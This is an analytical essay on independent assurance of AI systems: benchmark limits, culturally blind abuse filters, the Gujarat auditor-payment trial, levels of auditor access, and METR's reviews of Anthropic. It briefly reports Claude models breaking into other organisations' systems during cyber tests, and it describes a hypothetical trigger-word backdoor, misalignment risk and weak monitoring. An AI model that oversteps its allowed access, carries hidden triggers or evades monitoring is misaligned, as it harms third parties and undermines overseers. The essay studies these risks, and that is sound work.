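Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, deliberately kept questions that at least one model in their trial panel had failed, so the 86 per cent does not estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. It also cannot show that people are more consistent than the models. Four people answered one question from each group, once each, and were right 91 per cent of the time, but they did not have to get 16 answers right.

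The scoring rules affected some results too. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent. That is reasonable for harmless questions about mugs, but an assurer testing medical advice might want to treat some refusals as correct. Another Google model marked the answers. A check of the answers it marked wrong found that only 3 per cent might have been right, but the check did not cover the answers marked right, so it would have missed any wrong answers among them.

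Building the exam also showed how easily test questions go wrong. The researchers discarded 115 of the 251 question groups that people had confirmed were easy enough, because of faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variations that changed the task. An assurer who doesn't check her questions could easily blame a model for her own mistakes.

### Abuse that outsiders do not recognise

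A test that is valid in one country can also be invalid in another. Software that detects toxic language usually needs examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. People can only label abuse they recognise, and outsiders may miss an insult when a community uses an ordinary word for it, such as the name of an animal, a food or a neighbourhood.

Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of openly abusive messages and 10 per cent of coded ones. In the country where its developers built the test, 950 of every 1,000 abusive messages are open and 50 are coded, so the filter catches about 91 per cent of all abusive messages. In a second country, 400 are open and 600 are coded, so it catches 44 per cent. If the developers only translated their test for use in the second country, the score might stay near 91 per cent, because the translated test would contain few of the local insults.

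More data from the same source would make the 91 per cent figure more precise, but it would still be misleading. The vendor needs people who know the local insults. For the same reason, Tattle asked Hindi speakers from affected communities to write prompts, and Indian evaluators had to adapt a bias benchmark that left out caste.

Local people may also disagree. If three of ten reviewers recognise a slur and the other seven see an ordinary word, a majority vote labels the message harmless. The three may be the only ones who belong to the group it insults. Bean and colleagues recommend that evaluators describe who their reviewers are, check for meaningful differences between groups, and use measures that preserve disagreement. An assurer could then report that three in ten reviewers found the message abusive, and that all three came from the same community.

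This makes results harder to compare between countries. A filter that scores 90 per cent in both India and Brazil may have been tested on different insults and judged by different ideas of what counts as abuse. A company can still check whether its filter meets local expectations in each country, but it should be wary of averaging the two scores into a global one.

### How testers can get stronger evidence

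Evaluators have practical answers to many of these problems. The simplest is to combine methods that fail in different ways. Two methods that each miss 30 per cent of faults together miss only 9 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 30 per cent if they miss the same faults.

Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people and models work well together. Across 19 kinds of task, models tended to do better on those that people found harder (correlation −0.64). People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but easily counted objects, which the models did badly. People and models answered somewhat different questions, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the pattern.

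Using a second AI model to mark the first one's answers may help less. On one question about space and position, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes, although they came from three companies. An assurer who used one of those models to mark another's answers might have had a wrong answer marked correct.

Reporting uncertainty takes very little effort and would prevent many weak claims. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9 per cent on consistency and Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so a buyer should treat the two as equal on consistency and choose on price or other grounds.

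Testing a system where it is used, as the pairs in Singapore did, avoids having to guess whether the score from ARC Prize's standard set-up or its adapted one applies. But the result may not carry over to the next customer, so a company with thirty branches in ten countries may need several assessments.

Assurers also need to repeat their tests after updates, including ones the customer did not ask for. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that had tested a product on the first model would have started getting answers from the second. New versions can be much better, as when Claude Fable's consistency rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2, but assurers cannot tell from an old test result whether a product has improved or got worse.

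A retest works best if it includes questions the developer has not seen, so Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Between tests, customers have to rely on monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### What current tests can establish

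With these precautions, tests can support two kinds of conclusion well. The first is that one model did better than another on a particular set of questions, with a particular set-up, by more than chance would explain. The second is that a system has a particular fault. For example, one well-documented dangerous answer from the pharmacy's chatbot is enough to prove that it can give dangerous answers.

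Tests are much weaker evidence that a harm will not happen. The pharmacy's 300 clean tests could have missed rare dangerous answers and any fault that appeared only in questions about children. Ruling out a harm nobody has thought of is even harder, because the test includes no questions designed to detect it.

For harms like these, an assurer can get better evidence from the product's design than from its test scores. If the chatbot has no connection to the pharmacy's ordering system, it cannot order the wrong drug, even in a conversation that no tester imagined. The assurer can check that the connection is absent and try to get around the restriction. The restriction won't stop the chatbot from giving bad advice, but it removes one route to serious harm, and checking it doesn't require thousands of tests.

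Most buyers want to conclude that a product with a good score will work well for them. Bean and colleagues call this predictive validity, and researchers could test it directly. For example, they could record the benchmark scores of 40 pharmacy chatbots before launch, then have pharmacists read a random sample of each one's real answers for six months. Complaints alone would not be enough, since customers may never notice a wrong dose.

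If the 20 highest-scoring chatbots gave dangerous answers about as often as the other 20, buyers would have little reason to use that benchmark. If the top 20 gave far fewer, buyers could rely more on the score, at least for pharmacies like those in the study. The researchers should also give each chatbot a second test that local pharmacists write for its own customers. Comparing how well the two tests predict dangerous answers would show whether the local test was worth its extra cost.

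## Can assurers be independent and still see enough?

The company behind an AI system usually decides how much of it assurers can access and therefore test. It often pays them too, so assurers who displease the company can lose both their fees and their access. Assurers who need neither, such as the volunteers who compared grocery prices on Instacart, can publish what they like but see little more than customers do.

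Even a charity that takes no fee from a developer needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so refusing payment does not by itself make an assessor independent. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers of frontier AI take part in assessments voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. An assessor who hopes to see the next model may therefore avoid findings that would annoy the developer. Readers would struggle to notice, because a softened report on a risky system looks much like an honest report on a safe one.

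### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment comes from a trial of pollution audits at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial, which Raji and colleagues cited, and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

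The low prices of audits suggest that many auditors were writing down readings they had never taken. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random. One group of 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, they changed four things:

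1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

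Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers measure false reporting in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee, in rupees | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
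| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of particle readings as over the limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though the 39 per cent in the table suggests that some auditors still invented convenient numbers.

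Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, but the researchers could check this because 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so auditors reported more honestly when their incentives changed.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction,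 because the estimate fell by almost half when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

This trial tested four changes together and had too few plants to test them separately, so it can't isolate the effect of pooled funding, which people often cite it to support. A pooled fund alone might have achieved little, because an auditor could have taken the larger fee and still accepted a side payment from the plant. Repeat checks alone might also have failed, because auditors known for leniency would still have attracted clients.

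Reported pollution jumped under the new system just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The higher fee alone probably doesn't explain the auditors' honesty, because the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping it, while the fee rose by only 21,000.

### What carries over to AI

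A vendor that chooses and pays the auditor of its CV-screening tool has the same reason to prefer a lenient one as the factories in Gujarat did. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that certification and rotation alone will not prevent this conflict of interest, so governments that want to begin with a register of qualified people risk leaving it in place.

Repeat checks should also work for a tool like this, because a second auditor can recompute the selection ratio from the same records. Suppose an auditor examines 15 tools a year and wrongly passes four, close to the rate of false reporting in Gujarat. If a second team repeats three of the 15 audits at random, it has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. Because the auditor would face those odds every year, routine leniency would be unwise.

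The lesson is weaker where there is no agreed right answer. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same pipes and chimneys, with the same equipment, against a legal limit. Two competent assurers of a frontier model may reach different conclusions about whether it would deceive its developer, and a fund that paid them for agreeing would reward conformity as well as accuracy. The developer may also have changed the model before the second assurer tests it.

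The factories had reason to take a bad report seriously because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. A company whose AI fails an audit often faces no penalty, so honest reports might inform the public without leading the company to improve its product.

Finally, Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing frontier AI safety, and many specialise in one subject, such as biological risk. Random assignment could send a company an expert on the wrong risk. A regulator could still choose randomly among suitable assurers, but some fields may have only two or three.

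### Who else could pay

Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for assessing frontier AI. The table compares the main ways to reduce the companies' influence.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the assurer | Companies shopping for leniency | The regulator may lack the expertise to choose well |
| A regulator pays from a pooled fund | Assurers losing a fee over one bad report | Assurers may try to please the regulator |
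| The whole industry pays a levy | Dependence on any single company | An industry body may run the fund in its members' interests |
| An insurer pays | Assurers profiting from a satisfied developer | The insurer may ignore harms that never lead to a claim |
| Business customers pay | Developers controlling the fee | Each customer may wait for another to pay |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Assurers going easy on a future employer | Scarce experts spend time out of work |
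| Disclosure of financial ties | Readers trusting a report without knowing who paid | The conflict itself remains |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, because both care more about an accurate estimate of risk than about pleasing the client. They do not recommend any single payment model, since there is little evidence about how the alternatives perform. Insurers can also have conflicts of interest. AIUC, for example, sells insurance to the companies it certifies.

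A levy could be small. If frontier developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million a year, enough for a hundred audits at $1 million each. Deciding who controls the spending is harder. If developers controlled the fund, they could renew the contracts of agreeable assurers and drop the rest, which would again give assurers a reason to please the developers they assess.

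Credit ratings offer some evidence on making customers pay for assessments. Duflo and colleagues cite research on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Investors can buy ratings by subscription, but a small employer that wants one audit of one CV tool would have to find others to share the cost.

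Cooling-off periods are hard to sustain in such a small field. Suppose 300 people assess frontier AI and 30 a year want to move between assurance and developers, in either direction. A two-year wait would keep about 60 people waiting at any time, equal to a fifth of the workforce. A shorter wait, or a rule that only stops people from assessing a recent employer, would be easier to sustain.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the weakest, but a case from AI testing shows why it matters. The research group Epoch AI announced a difficult maths benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. It acknowledged OpenAI's support only that December, and confirmed publicly only in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Anyone comparing OpenAI's scores on the benchmark with a rival's would want to know both facts, though neither shows that the scores were wrong.

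### What an assurer can learn from each kind of access

Even an assurer with ideal funding can support only the conclusions that her access allows. The four assurance levels for frontier audits grade access by how much an auditor sees. The kind of information she sees also matters, as the CV tool shows.

| Access | What the assurer can find out | What she can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the vendor says it does, and whether its documents agree | Whether staff follow them |
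| Queries | How the tool ranks the CVs she submits | Why it ranks them that way, and how it treats CVs she didn't think to try |
| Model internals | Which details of a CV influence the ranking, and what the model can do without its safeguards | How employers use the ranking |
| Staff and records | What happened to real applicants, and why the vendor made its choices | Anything that people conceal or nobody wrote down |

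Queries are a poor way to find a fault that somebody has hidden. Suppose a dishonest developer trained the tool to favour any CV containing a certain word, chosen from 10,000 plausible ones. An assurer who tried 500 of them at random would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. With access to the training data, she might find it in an afternoon by searching for words that appear unusually often in the CVs labelled as good.

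Some questions are better answered with less access. Brundage and colleagues note that an assessor studying a model's abilities may need the company to lift its usual limits, while one checking whether the company catches misuse needs an ordinary account. If the company knows which account is the assessor's, its staff may treat it differently from a criminal's. A thorough assessment might therefore need one team inside the company and another that the company cannot identify.

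Records can reveal faults that a company's own search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

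The outsiders' involvement proved useful before they had read the extra transcripts, because preparing records for them made the company check what it had. But the public still depends on Anthropic's word that the wider search found nothing more. An assurer with access to the records could test that claim.

### Reasons for secrecy and ways to work around it

Companies have both sound and self-serving reasons for withholding some of this material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Privacy is another reason, because transcripts can contain customers' conversations and a hiring tool's records contain details of people's careers.

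Outside auditors may not need to take a company's sensitive material away. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive documents on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive for the auditors to see, though they would then have to check that the summary left out nothing important.

An assurer who needs only statistics can send a program to the data. The CV tool's vendor could run her code on its own servers and return only the selection rates, without sharing any CVs. She would need to combine very small groups, because if a group had one applicant and a reported selection rate of zero, anyone who knew the applicant would learn that the employer had rejected that person.

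Testing a secret model with secret questions is harder. The developer fears losing the model, and the assurer fears that the developer will train the next version on the questions. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, can help both sides. The developer sends in the model and the assurer sends in the questions, both encrypted. The chip produces a signed record that lets each of them confirm it is running the program they agreed on. That program runs the questions through the model, scores the answers and releases only the score.

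The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure evaluation of this kind. Even when the technology works, the assurer needs separate proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. An assurer who receives only a score may also miss a strange answer that would have prompted a better question. Enclaves don't help with interviews, which may be the only way to learn that a manager overruled a safety team.

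Another solution is to have an assurer check a company's redactions. Brundage and colleagues describe a case in which METR read an unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. This takes far less work than a full audit and stops a company from using trade secrets as an excuse to remove bad news.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has assessed Anthropic's safety reports several times in 2026 and saw more as the year went on. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. It found the evidence clearly presented on the whole but wanted more analysis in places. METR was more critical in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on a report dated February 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models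 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

The fullest example of what access can add came in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that Anthropic would probably have learned of severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and restrictions would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave.

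Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

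This disagreement is larger than it first appears, and a reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss it. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm unnoticed, the reassurance weakens with every more capable model, but some of it should last if the risk is low because the alignment training and monitoring work well.

Access changed METR's view of the monitoring in particular. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of the report, and seeing them in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, people who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could not show them the examples, but it could tell them that the examples had lowered its confidence in the monitoring.

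The terms gave METR little formal independence, because Anthropic could redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. They relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report. They could judge whether its argument was coherent, but they could not have detected a serious incident that Anthropic had left out or failed to notice.

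### More access and less evidence in public

By the time METR published the October review, Anthropic had agreed to new terms for later work. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), they have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

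On 5 November, METR published two reports based on its deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

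| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of research |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's power over publication | It could veto the review or redact any part | It could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

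The better access thus led to a report that outsiders were less able to check. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because the assessment was about how the company speeds up its research.

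The redactions matter more here than they would in a report of how many tests a company ran, because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Six people had to weigh conflicting signs about where AI research is heading. Outside experts might weigh those signs differently, but they can't see the redacted evidence.

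Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to relying on private judgement. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is still so young that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify, and that standards cannot develop from opaque judgements. This is a persuasive argument for publishing much more, but some evidence will remain dangerous to release or valuable to rivals. A second assurer with the same access to that evidence could at least show whether two independent groups interpret it the same way.

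### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account at all, and argues that it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The first charge draws on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic, because an accountant generally can't audit people she has lived with or dated.

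Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These rules address financial ties well but don't cover friendships between evaluators and staff. A team that works in Anthropic's offices with tools it provides also depends on the company for its daily work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments sometimes place inside banks. The comparison omits the most important difference, which is that an AI company can ask its embedded evaluators to leave, while a bank has no such power over its supervisor.

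METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It said publicly that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. After the new terms were announced, METR called another report far from adequate, but still published two more assessments of the company in November. In this case, at least, criticism did not end the relationship. But a company can welcome criticism of its reasoning without much harm to itself. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

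An assurer that relies on several companies could be harder for any one of them to punish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none of them could veto the joint report. If one had withdrawn after seeing a draft, its absence would have been easy to notice. But the exercise was voluntary, and METR did not design it to hold companies robustly to account.

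Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. This would reduce its reliance on METR's judgement if more than one evaluator looked at the same question, but if each takes a different subject, a mistake by any of them could still go unnoticed.

A legal right of access would address more of these objections than any change in how assurers are paid. If the law required the largest developers to admit an accredited assurer, a company could no longer end an assessment by withdrawing permission. Critics would still have reason to worry about social ties and about who accredits the assurers. Until such a law exists, companies that admit assurers will attract more criticism than those that admit nobody, so a lack of bad reviews is not a sign of safety.

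### Testing payment and access separately

Researchers could repeat the Gujarat experiment using hiring tools with known faults, assigning auditors in three ways. In the first group, the vendor would choose and pay the auditor. In the second, the vendor would choose but a fund would pay. In the third, an outside body would choose and the fund would pay. Comparing the groups would show how much it matters who chooses the auditor, separately from who pays, which the original experiment could not show. A second team should repeat a sample of audits in every group, without telling the auditors which ones.

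Such a trial is affordable if the effect is large. Suppose vendors' auditors wrongly pass 29 per cent of faulty tools and a better arrangement cuts this to 5 per cent, as in Gujarat. Researchers would need about 40 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the improvement were half as large, they would need about 200 in each group.

There are too few frontier developers for a trial like that, but two teams could assess the same model at the same time. The developer would pay one team and a fund would pay the other. Both would have the same access, and they would have no contact until both had submitted their conclusions. A single pair of reports would prove little, since two honest teams can disagree. But if the team paid by the developer were more favourable in nine pairs out of ten, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

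The value of access is easier to measure, because one team can do it alone. An assurer would record her estimate of the risk after reading the public report, after reading the unredacted version, and after seeing the records and interviewing staff. She could publish all three estimates even if the evidence stayed secret. Companies would have a weak case for offering documents alone if the last step often changed her estimate. If it rarely did, assurers could spend less time inside the company and more time testing its products.
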